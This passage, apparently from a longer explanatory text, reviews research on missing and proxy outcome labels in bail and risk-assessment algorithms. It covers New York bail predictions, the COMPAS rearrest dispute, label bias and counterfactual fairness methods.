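A court that followed the model would also free some people whom judges had jailed, and no one can observe whether those people would have missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in these missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. In the example of 100 people, this method assigns 8 missed court dates to the 40 people in jail, because 20% of the released people missed court. To avoid biasing the test, the researchers took the substitute outcomes from cases they had used neither to train the model nor to test it.

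They then simulated a court that jails people strictly in order of predicted risk. In the final article, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, such a court could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, also did better than the judges, but the gain from the boosted trees was about a quarter larger.

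The simulated gains are less certain than the comparison between judges. If 16 of the 40 people in jail would have missed court, the method has estimated their risk at half its true level, and releasing them would lead to more missed court dates than the simulation shows. Kleinberg and colleagues report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges can see that is missing from the data. The simulation also assumes that the ranking decides every case, but judges who receive a score can ignore it. Researchers later studied this issue in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

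The New York judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which included items such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone who would come to court. The model therefore did better than judges who had the checklist, however much weight they gave it.

### The predicted judge

Judges meet the defendant, so one might expect them to do better than any model that uses only the file. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to estimate the probability that a judge would release someone with each defendant's record. They then simulated a court that releases people in order of these probabilities.

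This "predicted judge" is based only on how judges usually treat such a record, so it leaves out details like a nervous manner or a mother in the public gallery. It did much better than the real judges, though it should have done worse if such details helped them to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual practice is mostly noise, perhaps a passing mood or a detail of the case that stands out more than it should. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), who later examined New York judges' predictions of failure to appear, think the task is hard for anyone because people generally reason poorly about probabilities.

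"Noise" here is measured only against missed court dates. If a judge releases a risky defendant because no one else can care for her children, the judge has a reason for departing from usual practice, but the test counts the release as an error. That may have been correct under the New York law of the time, which allowed judges to consider only whether she would return to court. Even so, the result is evidence that judges predicted inconsistently only to the extent that they were trying to predict.

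### Outcomes the model does not predict

Kleinberg and colleagues call a more general form of this difficulty omitted payoff bias. A model may beat judges at predicting one outcome because the judges were also pursuing others. Judges in New York might have worried about violence, whatever the law said, or about racial inequality in the jails.

Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced every category of new crime, including the most serious, because the risks tend to be correlated. So even a judge who cared more about robbery than about missed hearings would have benefited from the ranking. The researchers then trained the model to predict violent crime instead. In the 2017 working paper, this version could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without jailing more people. The data record such crimes only as arrests, which have their own biases as labels.

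The law at the time would not have allowed a New York court to use the violent-crime version, because judges could not weigh that risk. Changing the label changed which latent quantity the model estimated as worthiness. A model trained on missed court dates reduces violence as a side effect, but one trained on violence reduces it further, so the choice of label matters even when the two quantities are correlated.

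Kleinberg and colleagues found that a suitably designed ranking could reduce missed court dates, the jail population and racial disparities in jail at the same time. They repeated the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties. Most of those states let judges consider public safety, so the label was any missed court date or new arrest. The simulated gains in the working paper were smaller than in New York City, with 18.8% fewer such events for the same number of releases, or 24.5% fewer people in jail for the same number of events.

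"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" studies bail because the law made that decision depend almost entirely on a single prediction. It does not extend its argument to sentencing, which also depends on retribution, deterrence and remorse. Nobody has measured these, so a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge may still recommend worse sentences.

### New York law since then

That description of New York bail is out of date. Pressure for reform grew after Kalief Browder's suicide in 2015. *New York City jails* recounts that police arrested him in 2010, when he was sixteen, for allegedly stealing a backpack, and that he then spent three years in jail on Rikers Island. In 2019 the state legislature rewrote the bail law. From January 2020, judges could no longer set money bail or order detention for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. For the remaining charges, the test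 became whether the defendant posed a risk of fleeing to avoid prosecution, which is narrower than a risk of missing court. Amendments in 2020, 2022 and 2023 allowed bail for more charges and gave judges more discretion over conditions, but none introduced a general test of dangerousness.

Since the reform, worthiness has had an observed part. The charge (v) determines whether the risk (z) may lead to jail, so the rule has become w = f(v, z). When a person is accused of shoplifting, a court can usually decide against jail from the charge alone, without estimating risk. The reform also changed the data. Judges now release nearly everyone who faces a minor charge, so most of the outcomes that used to be missing for these charges are now recorded. Outcomes are still missing for the serious charges, where errors do the most harm. The city also worked with ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation,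 on a new release assessment for judges, meant to keep court appearance high, detention low and racial disparities small.

### Discrimination between people with the same latent outcome

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model discriminates. A fair test would compare white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, but nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found a way to make this comparison for whole groups without knowing every defendant's outcome.

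They studied 595,186 New York City cases from the same five years, heard by 268 judges. Their latent quantity, which they call qualification, is whether a person would miss court or be rearrested if released. They describe the judges as free to consider both risks, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues read state law as permitting judges to consider only flight risk. Their algorithm closely followed the design of Kleinberg and colleagues and did not use race. It recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released.

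The measure of discrimination, Δ, is an average of two racial gaps in how often the algorithm recommends release. One is the gap among people who would stay out of trouble, and the other is the gap among people who would not. With μ as the share of all defendants who would get into trouble if released,

Δ = (1 − μ) · (gap among those who would not) + μ · (gap among those who would).

To compute this, Arnold and colleagues needed two unknown numbers for each race. One is the rate of misconduct if judges released everybody. The other is the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would commit misconduct.

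Both would be easy to find if the city had a "supremely lenient" judge, who releases almost everyone. This judge's cases would have hardly any missing outcomes, and because a rota assigns judges to shifts, they would be typical of all cases. No such judge exists, so the researchers fitted a curve to the data from real judges and extended it. In the earlier example, the strict judge released 60% of defendants, of whom 20% missed court, and the lenient judge released 80%, of whom 22.5% missed court. A straight line through these two points reaches 25% when everyone is released. The formula of Chen and colleagues gave 30% from the same figures. Both estimates lie within the range of 18% to 38%, and they differ only because the methods make different assumptions about people whom neither judge released.

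The curve is better supported with 268 judges than with two, though its last stretch is still an extrapolation. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They estimate Δ at 7.9 percentage points, which is 76% of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. Curves of other shapes gave estimates of 8.0 and 8.6 points. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk tool, gave 6.7.

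Most of the racial disparity is among defendants who would get into trouble if released. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would stay out of trouble, the gap was statistically significant only when the algorithm released far fewer people than the judges did.

Whether this is unfair depends on what makes two defendants equal. Arnold and colleagues compare people with the same outcome. If worthiness is instead the probability of the outcome, a rule can treat equals equally and still produce a positive Δ. Suppose every defendant has a risk of either 0.2 or 0.6, and the court releases everyone at 0.2 and nobody at 0.6. In a group of 100 with 80 people at the lower risk, 28 would get into trouble, and the court releases 16 of those 28, or 57%. In a group of 100 with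 50 people at each level, 40 would get into trouble, and the court releases 10 of those 40, or 25%. Δ is large even though people with the same risk got the same decision. Arnold and colleagues deliberately include in Δ what economists call accurate statistical discrimination, meaning unequal treatment that follows from correct predictions. Someone who thinks bail should depend on risk alone will not regard all of the 7.9 points as unfair.

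They also calculated the disparity from released defendants only. The result was 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, so in this case the missing outcomes had little effect on the measurement of discrimination. Correcting for them still helped in building models. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) removed the systematic differences in inputs between white and Black defendants with the same potential outcome. Their new algorithms eliminated the disparity and also predicted more accurately, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes.

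### Five ways to fill the blanks in Pennsylvania

Many designers have no rota of judges to use, so they must choose how to fill in the missing outcomes for defendants who were denied bail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) tested how much that choice matters, using 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8% of defendants had missed court, but only 0.01% of those denied bail had, usually because of an escape or a death.

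They treated an outcome as unknown whenever detention had probably produced it. These cases included people who had not paid their bail in full, 99.3% of whom appeared in court, usually brought there from jail. They then trained models with five treatments of the unknown cases. The last column of the table shows each treatment applied to the 100 similar defendants from the beginning, of whom 60 went free and 12 missed court.

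| Treatment of people in jail | What a designer has to assume | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | They would all have come back if released | 12% |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | None would have come back, so the judge was always right | 52% |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants | 20% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data contain everything that influenced the judge, and everyone had some chance of release | 20% |
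| Copy the outcomes of similar released people | Similarity on paper means similar behaviour | 12% or 20% |

Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two rows, which are the ends of the range, as lower and upper bounds. Weighting changes nothing in the example because all 100 records look alike. Copying gives a rate of 12% if each person in jail is assigned the most common outcome among similar released people, since all 40 then count as appearing, and 20% if each is assigned the average outcome.

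Steging and Zbiegień combined the five treatments with three types of model: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), and boosted trees like those in the New York research. On a common set of test cases, the predictions depended more on the treatment of the unknown labels than on the type of model, except that weighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving people out. The treatment also affected which features the boosted trees relied on. The leading offence and the type of attorney ranked in the top three under all five treatments, but twelve other features reached the top fifteen under only some of them.

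All fifteen combinations had similar accuracy on released defendants, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A developer who picked a model by its test score would have had almost no reason to prefer one treatment to another, although the treatments led to different predictions for the people a court would have to decide about. These are weak models, and better ones might respond differently to the choice of label. Steging and Zbiegień did not set out to build the best possible classifier, and their data held much less information than the bail reports that judges see.

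Each treatment also has legal consequences. Keeping the recorded label teaches a model that the people judges considered most dangerous are very likely to appear, since guards brought them to court. Labelling all detained people as failures treats past judges' predictions as fact, and detentions based on the model then produce more such labels. This is especially hard on the poor. About a third of people in pretrial detention in the United States are there because they cannot pay bail, and this labelling would record them as people who would have fled.

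Leaving out detained defendants preserves whatever pattern the judges followed in choosing whom to release, even though it looks neutral. Steging and Zbiegień worry about how weighting or copying affects a defendant's ability to object. A defendant can dispute a recorded missed court date by showing that the hearing was moved, but can't dispute an imputed one, because it concerns a day the defendant spent in jail. Steging and Zbiegień do not recommend any of the five approaches.

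The Pennsylvania records name the magistrate in each case. Steging and Zbiegień removed that field because the magistrate's identity should not affect whether someone comes to court. But the methods of Arnold and colleagues require it, so if any Pennsylvania court assigns its magistrates more or less at random, researchers could use the field to find out which of the five assumptions is closest to the truth there.

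## Rearrest in the COMPAS data: a label that stands in for reoffending

New York's records of missed court dates were blank for everyone in jail. Records from Broward County, Florida, are the standard example of a different problem, in which nearly everyone has a label but it records the wrong event. They show whether people were arrested again, but the court wanted to know whether they would commit a new crime.

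Judges in the county received scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) when they decided on pretrial release. Northpointe, which sold the tool, kept its formula secret. COMPAS rates a person's risk of recidivism from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. If a court cares only about that risk, worthiness is purely latent, as it was in New York.

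### The dispute of 2016

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of scores that the county had issued in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters looked up which defendants had a new arrest within two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. These are their results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
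| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| High score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second row. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe's researchers replied by citing the last row, where Black and white defendants with high scores had nearly the same chance of a new arrest.

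Both sides had their numbers right. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four rows constrain one another. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of high scorers with a new arrest, FPR the share of people without a new arrest who had a high score, and FNR the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

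Suppose that in both groups, 60% of defendants with high scores are rearrested, and the tool misses 35% of those who are rearrested. Since the rearrest rate p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rate must be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. As long as p differs between the groups, only a score whose high ratings were never wrong could equalise all three rates.

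Every term in that formula is a count of arrests. ProPublica treated 805 Black and 349 white defendants as wrongly labelled because they had a high score and no new arrest, but some of them may have committed crimes that the police never solved. Northpointe's defence has the same weakness, since some of the rearrested people it counted as correctly predicted may have committed no new crime. The two sides disagreed about which error rate matters, but both measured errors against rearrest.

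*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Matias Barenstein, 2019) found a separate fault in the arrest records. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest, so the file included too many people who had been rearrested. This inflates the figures in the first and last rows of the table but does not affect the second, which covers only people without a new arrest. As in New York, arrest records also give little evidence of what people in jail would have done if free.

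### Two arrests, four offences or eight

Two hypothetical men, Cole and Reed, each have two past arrests. Cole lives where the police patrol heavily, and any offence there has a 0.5 chance of leading to an arrest. The chance is 0.25 for Reed. Two arrests therefore suggest about four offences by Cole and eight by Reed.

People's offending tends to drift back towards the average. Suppose the average is six offences in both neighbourhoods and each man moves halfway towards it. Cole then commits five further offences and Reed seven. If each man's chance of arrest per offence stays the same as before, Cole can expect 2.5 new arrests and Reed 1.75. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly rank Cole higher, but a judge who reads its output as a forecast of crime will wrongly expect Cole to offend more than Reed. If the model used only past arrests, it would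 rank them equal, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, turn this into a general result about label bias, their term for systematic error in the recorded outcome. Their model has five variables, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Z is the level of policing in a neighbourhood. B₀ and B₁ are a person's criminal behaviour in an earlier and a later period, and A₀ and A₁ are that person's arrests in the same two periods:

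B₀ = βZ + noise, and B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, and A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise.

The noise terms in behaviour have covariance δ, which represents whatever makes a person's offending persist. A designer can see the neighbourhood (Z), earlier arrests (A₀) and later arrests (A₁), but not behaviour. The "simple" model predicts later arrests from earlier arrests, and the "complex" model also uses the neighbourhood.

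Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. The complex model, which has more information, always predicted arrests better than the simple one, but it predicted behaviour worse when β was small. When β is zero, their formulas imply a mean squared error on behaviour of 0.98 for the simple model and 1.14 for the complex one. The complex model therefore does worse in this case than assigning everyone the average, which would give an error of 1.

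Their theorem gives a condition for when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the features the model keeps and Z the feature in question. Dropping Z improves predictions of Y if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with one of the two outcomes and negatively correlated with the other. For a model that gives Z a fixed weight c, the theorem implies that

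error with Z − error without Z = c · [Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2 · Cov(Y, Z | X)],

where the errors are mean squared errors on the true outcome and the covariances are averages over X. If c is positive, Z helps only when its covariance with the truth is more than half its covariance with the proxy. With the other parameters at 0.4, β has to reach about 0.38 before that happens. A designer should therefore leave the neighbourhood out unless it affects behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects arrests.

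This does not apply to every imperfect label. The supplement to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also proves that extra features still help if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise. If the police missed offences at random, at the same rate everywhere, Cole and Reed would pose no problem.

### Real arrests, simulated crimes

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then moved to 25,918 felony cases from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the complex model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both learned to predict real rearrests. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, giving each person a probability of

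logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + ½ · past arrests + ρZ),

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ stands for what one believes about offending in these districts once age and past arrests are the same. For a thirty-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of reoffending outside a heavily policed district. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

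The researchers asked how often each model would rank a random reoffender above a random person who did not reoffend. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was clearly positive. Because the researchers chose ρ themselves, a county cannot use these results alone to decide which model to use. The choice depends on what the county believes about ρ, and arrest records don't provide an estimate of it.

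That belief is open to dispute. Police chiefs send patrols where they think crime is high, and if they are right, neighbourhood may predict offending even among people with identical arrest records. A defender of the complex model needs that relationship to be fairly strong. Evidence from some settings supports the opposite concern. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure actual speeding and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied by neighbourhood after accounting for how much people sped.

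Dropping a feature is a crude remedy. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) reworks the same artificial example with a measurement model, which treats behaviour as unknown and specifies how it produces arrests. The model uses the neighbourhood to correct for policing, just as one would to estimate eight offences from Reed's two arrests. It performed better than both the simple and the complex model at every value of β, and almost as well as a model trained on behaviour itself.

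It did so because the researchers gave it nearly correct values of β and γ. Wrong values reduced its accuracy, and a wrong β also brought back errors that varied by neighbourhood. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that the true values may be unattainable for crime, where predictions rest on untestable assumptions. An ordinary regression on arrests also rests on such assumptions, but they are implicit. With a measurement model, a court can at least vary β and see whether a defendant's score changes.

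### How arrests relate to offences

The chance of arrest affects racial comparisons only if it differs by race, and for drug offences there is good reason to think it does. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. Those shares imply nearly three times as many arrests per Black user as per non-Black user. The comparison is rough, because drug arrests include dealers and a count of users doesn't reflect how often people use drugs or whether they do so in public. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, and that Black people are arrested for possessing it at about twice the rate of white people.

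With violent crime, by contrast, victims often see the offender, so police reports can record the offender's race even when no arrest follows. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) used such reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016 to compare arrest rates for violent incidents involving Black offenders with those involving white offenders. The size and direction of the racial gap depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence.

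That study could include only crimes that someone had reported. *Estimating the likelihood of arrest from police records*, a follow-up by Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, adjusted for unreported crimes, which lowered the estimated likelihood of arrest considerably. On average, incidents with white offenders led to an arrest more often than incidents with Black offenders, but the differences tended to be small after the follow-up also adjusted for the characteristics of the crimes.

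The usual assumption that arrest data exaggerate Black offending is well supported for drugs but poorly supported for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the bias extends to violent crime, partly because Black people make up a larger share of violent-crime arrests than of convictions. That comparison does not establish who committed the offences, because prosecutors and juries also affect who is convicted. The incident reports are closer to the conduct itself.

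The label in the COMPAS dispute counted an arrest for possessing drugs the same as an arrest for robbery, so the error in the label depends on the mix of offences in Broward County. A label restricted to violent arrests would probably be less distorted by race. But it would give a model far fewer events to learn from, because violent rearrests are relatively rare, and it would change what the model predicts by leaving out crimes such as burglary, which a court may also care about.

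### Spending and sickness

Unlike criminal justice, health care has data that record both the proxy and something close to the truth for the same people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that picked patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the tool predicted patients' costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients.

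The researchers trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of patients with the top 3% of scores. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The share rose because the second model ranked patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed a synthetic version of these data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept the flawed label, future cost, and changed the features. Their complex model had 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race. Their simple model used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the simple model found more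 of these patients, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is the counterpart of neighbourhood here, because it predicts future cost better than it predicts illness.

In a second example, a doctor's diagnosis is a proxy for diabetes, and a blood test is much closer to the truth. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite estimates that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, against 16% of those with insurance. Suppose there were 100 cases of diabetes among 1,000 uninsured people and another 100 among 1,000 insured people. A model trained on diagnoses would make the uninsured, who have worse access to doctors, look healthier. It would put their average risk at 7.1% and that of the insured at 8.4%, when it is 10% for both.

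Including group membership in the model does not solve this. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained a model on diabetes diagnoses, with race and ethnicity among its inputs. It still underestimated diabetes in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Checking the model against diagnoses alone would not have exposed the problem. The researchers found it because a national survey had tested participants' blood whether or not they had ever seen a doctor about diabetes.

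The survey also makes a correction possible. Mikhaeil and colleagues fed the known shares of undiagnosed people into a measurement model, and its predictions then closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. No such test exists for reoffending. Surveys ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered, but nobody has a reliable record of which COMPAS defendants broke the law without being caught.

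### Whether fairness costs accuracy

A designer can require a model to treat groups alike, for instance by labelling the same share of each as high-risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* that such constraints endanger the public. A court that jails everyone above a single risk threshold would have to free some people above it and jail others below it to equalise the groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated from the Broward County data that equal detention rates would raise violent crime by 9%, and equal false positive rates by 7%.

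Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make the same argument about diabetes, where they can check it against blood tests. Screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. Equal screening rates would require a threshold of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. This would harm members of both groups, because some white patients would have pointless tests and some Asian patients would miss useful ones.

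Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that in criminal justice the supposed loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint is an artefact of the label. Accuracy in the COMPAS data is measured against rearrest. If rearrest exaggerates the risk that Black defendants pose, a constraint that lowers their scores moves predictions away from rearrest and closer to actual reoffending, so some of the apparent errors are corrections. They also argue that there are usually many models with about the same accuracy, so a developer can often find a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy.

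The logic of the first argument is sound, and the health-care data show that a model can get worse at predicting its label while getting better at finding the people who matter. Whether it happens in Broward County is an empirical matter. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai fitted standard and constrained models and compared their predictions with two-year arrest records, after correcting the error Barenstein had found. They use "false positive" in two opposite senses, but the definition in their conclusion fits the counts. On that reading, their figures for 1,244 test cases imply the following:

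| Model | Labelled high-risk | High-risk label, no new arrest | Low-risk label, new arrest | Correct about rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first comparison | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
| Equal shares labelled high-risk | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Standard, second comparison | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| Constrained towards equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |
| Everyone labelled low-risk | 0 | 0 | 441 | 64.5% |

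The model with equal shares achieves equality by labelling almost nobody high-risk. It puts 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others in the low-risk class, and it is barely more accurate than a rule that uses no information about the defendants.

An imperfect label is unlikely to rescue that result. Suppose the constraint moved 277 people from high-risk to low-risk, of whom 190 had a new arrest and 87 did not. Accuracy about true reoffending would fall unless at most half of the 277 reoffended. Even if none of the 87 did, at least 52 of the 190 people arrested would need to be innocent of any new offence. Undetected crimes among the 87 would raise that minimum. The share who reoffended could be low enough if the target is violent crime, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai often treat as the real concern, because an arrest for drug possession would then not count. But violent reoffending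 is rare enough that labelling everyone low-risk would also be highly accurate.

The comparison on error rates supports their case much better. The constrained model labels about half as many people high-risk, yet its accuracy in predicting rearrest falls by only 0.6 percentage points. If it also only moved people out of the high-risk group, 110 of the 212 people it moved were rearrested and 102 were not. This split is so even that a few wrongful arrests or unsolved crimes would determine whether accuracy in predicting actual reoffending rose or fell, and we cannot tell which from the arrest records.

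Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint might correct too much or too little. But elsewhere they claim that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased in predicting reoffending should expect a constrained version to predict it no less accurately, which does not follow. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, but unequal policing produces rearrest rates of 40% and 20%. The true gap is 10 points and the recorded gap is 20. A constraint that treats the groups as identical implies a gap of zero, which is also off by 10 points.

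They also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. The second statement weakens the first, because without such data there is no evidence of equal rates either. Equal rates may still be a reasonable starting assumption, as in the worldview that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal", but the COMPAS data do not support or refute it, so adopting it is the designer's choice.

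Their claim that models amplify bias has a different weakness. In the COMPAS scores, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high-risk, and in the predictions of a model trained on those records they were 2.66 times as likely. According to the paper's appendix, the model learned to predict the COMPAS score itself, split into high and low. The increase therefore shows what happened when one model imitated another, not the effect of training on rearrest.

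The objection to Corbett-Davies and colleagues is also weaker than it appears, because they measured the loss in public safety by violent rearrests. If racial gaps in arrest for violent crime are small, and white offenders are if anything more likely to be arrested, correcting the label would not remove that loss. The objection is stronger against studies that count any arrest, as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

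For that broader label, we can at least calculate how unequal policing would have to be to explain the whole gap in rearrest. In ProPublica's figures, the rearrest rate was 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This calculation assumes that police arrest only people who reoffend and that all reoffenders in a group have the same chance of arrest. If that chance is 1.3 times as high for Black reoffenders, the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If it is the same for both groups, the whole gap in rearrest reflects a gap in reoffending. If it is twice as high for Black reoffenders, as the marijuana figures suggest for that offence, white defendants reoffended more often, and even giving high scores to equal shares of both groups would be too harsh on Black defendants.

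A constraint on the model's output applies the same adjustment whichever of these three ratios is right. Sharad Goel, who helped produce both the estimate of fairness trade-offs and the theorem about label bias, has joined co-authors in recommending work on the inputs and the label instead. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible and using it to test which features help, even if the sample is too small to train a model. For reoffending, where the true outcome may be impossible to collect, they suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions. A county could run that simulation before it buys a tool, and reject any feature that improves predictions of crime only under assumptions its officials do not believe.

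## The COMPAS data recomputed without the effects of race

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about error rates, but both assumed that COMPAS should predict a defendant's risk in the actual world. Bothmann and colleagues argue that if race is a protected attribute, a court should instead compare defendants by the risk each would have in a world where race had no effect on it. They recomputed predictions for the COMPAS data on this basis and present the results as an illustration of the method.

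### Two kinds of unfair treatment

As before, π is a person's probability of the outcome in the actual world. Bothmann and colleagues call a court's treatment of people descriptively unfair if it relies on a wrong estimate of π, which can happen even when no protected attribute is involved.

Treatment can also be normatively unfair even if the model estimates π correctly. Suppose police in one town stop young Black men so often that a Black man has four prior offences on his record, while a white man who behaved the same way has two. The Black man loses his job because of his longer record, and unemployment makes a new arrest more likely. His π is in fact higher, partly because of his race.

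Bothmann and colleagues therefore replace π with ψ, the person's probability of the outcome in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, or FiND world. People there still differ in race, but race has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through something such as a criminal record. Worthiness, w = ψ, is still latent, but a norm now determines which latent quantity the court should use.

### How the adjustment works

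*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) turned the idea into an algorithm. The algorithm begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. For the COMPAS data, arrows might run from race to prior offences and from both to rearrest. In the FiND version of the graph, no arrows leave race. To approximate the FiND world, the designer changes the value of every variable that race affects but keeps each person's rank the same.

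Take a non-white man of thirty with six prior offences, and let white defendants be the reference group.

1. One model predicts prior offences from age among non-white defendants, and another does so among white defendants. For a thirty-year-old they predict 4 and 2.5.
2. The man has two more prior offences than the first model predicts.
3. Among non-white defendants, 80% have a smaller surplus than his.
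4. Among white defendants, the surplus at the same rank is 1.5.
5. The adjusted record is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 prior offences.

The designer alters the recorded outcome in a similar way, so a man who was rearrested may count as not having been. The designer then trains a new model on the altered data, without race as an input. To score a new defendant, the tool first adjusts the defendant's record and then applies the model.

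The tool therefore needs each defendant's race as an input, which COMPAS does not use. Two thirty-year-olds with six prior offences each would usually get different scores if one was white and the other was not.

### The recomputed predictions

Bothmann and colleagues compared a model trained on the actual data with one trained on the altered data. The average predicted risk for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points, with individual predictions falling for 76% of them and rising for 24%. The weight on prior offences dropped from 0.15 to 0.05. The predicted risk for one 63-year-old man with 23 prior offences fell from 0.83 to 0.30.

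The lower weight could account for most of the change in this man's prediction. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs on the log-odds scale, so a reduction of 0.10 per offence over 23 offences lowers his log-odds by 2.3. That alone would take his prediction from 0.83 to about 0.33. The lower weight may also explain why some predictions rose, because when prior offences count for less, people with short records lose some of their advantage over people with long ones.

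The reason the weight fell so far is less clear. If white defendants are the reference group and the adjustment works as intended, the new model should reproduce the link between prior offences and rearrest among white defendants. So either that link is much weaker among white defendants than among all defendants, or the adjustment weakened it.

The altered labels could have this effect. The algorithm ranks people by how far their outcome exceeded the prediction. Among people with a new arrest, those with the longest records tend to rank lowest, because their arrests were the least surprising. They are the most likely to lose the rearrest label when the algorithm lowers the rearrest rate to that of white defendants, which leaves the remaining rearrests less closely related to prior offences. Fitting a model to white defendants alone would help to show which explanation is right.

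### Counterfactual fairness on a small graph

The FiND world resembles an earlier idea. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changing accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates the condition formally. For a prediction Ŷ, a person with features x and protected attribute a, and any other value a′ of the attribute,

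P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here U stands for unobserved background facts about the person, which stay fixed when the attribute changes.

Suppose that, in the graph race → prior offences → rearrest, being non-white adds exactly two prior offences to a person's record, and the chance of rearrest is 0.1 plus 0.1 for each prior offence. A non-white man with five prior offences has a risk of 0.6. Had he been white, he would have had three prior offences and a risk of 0.4.

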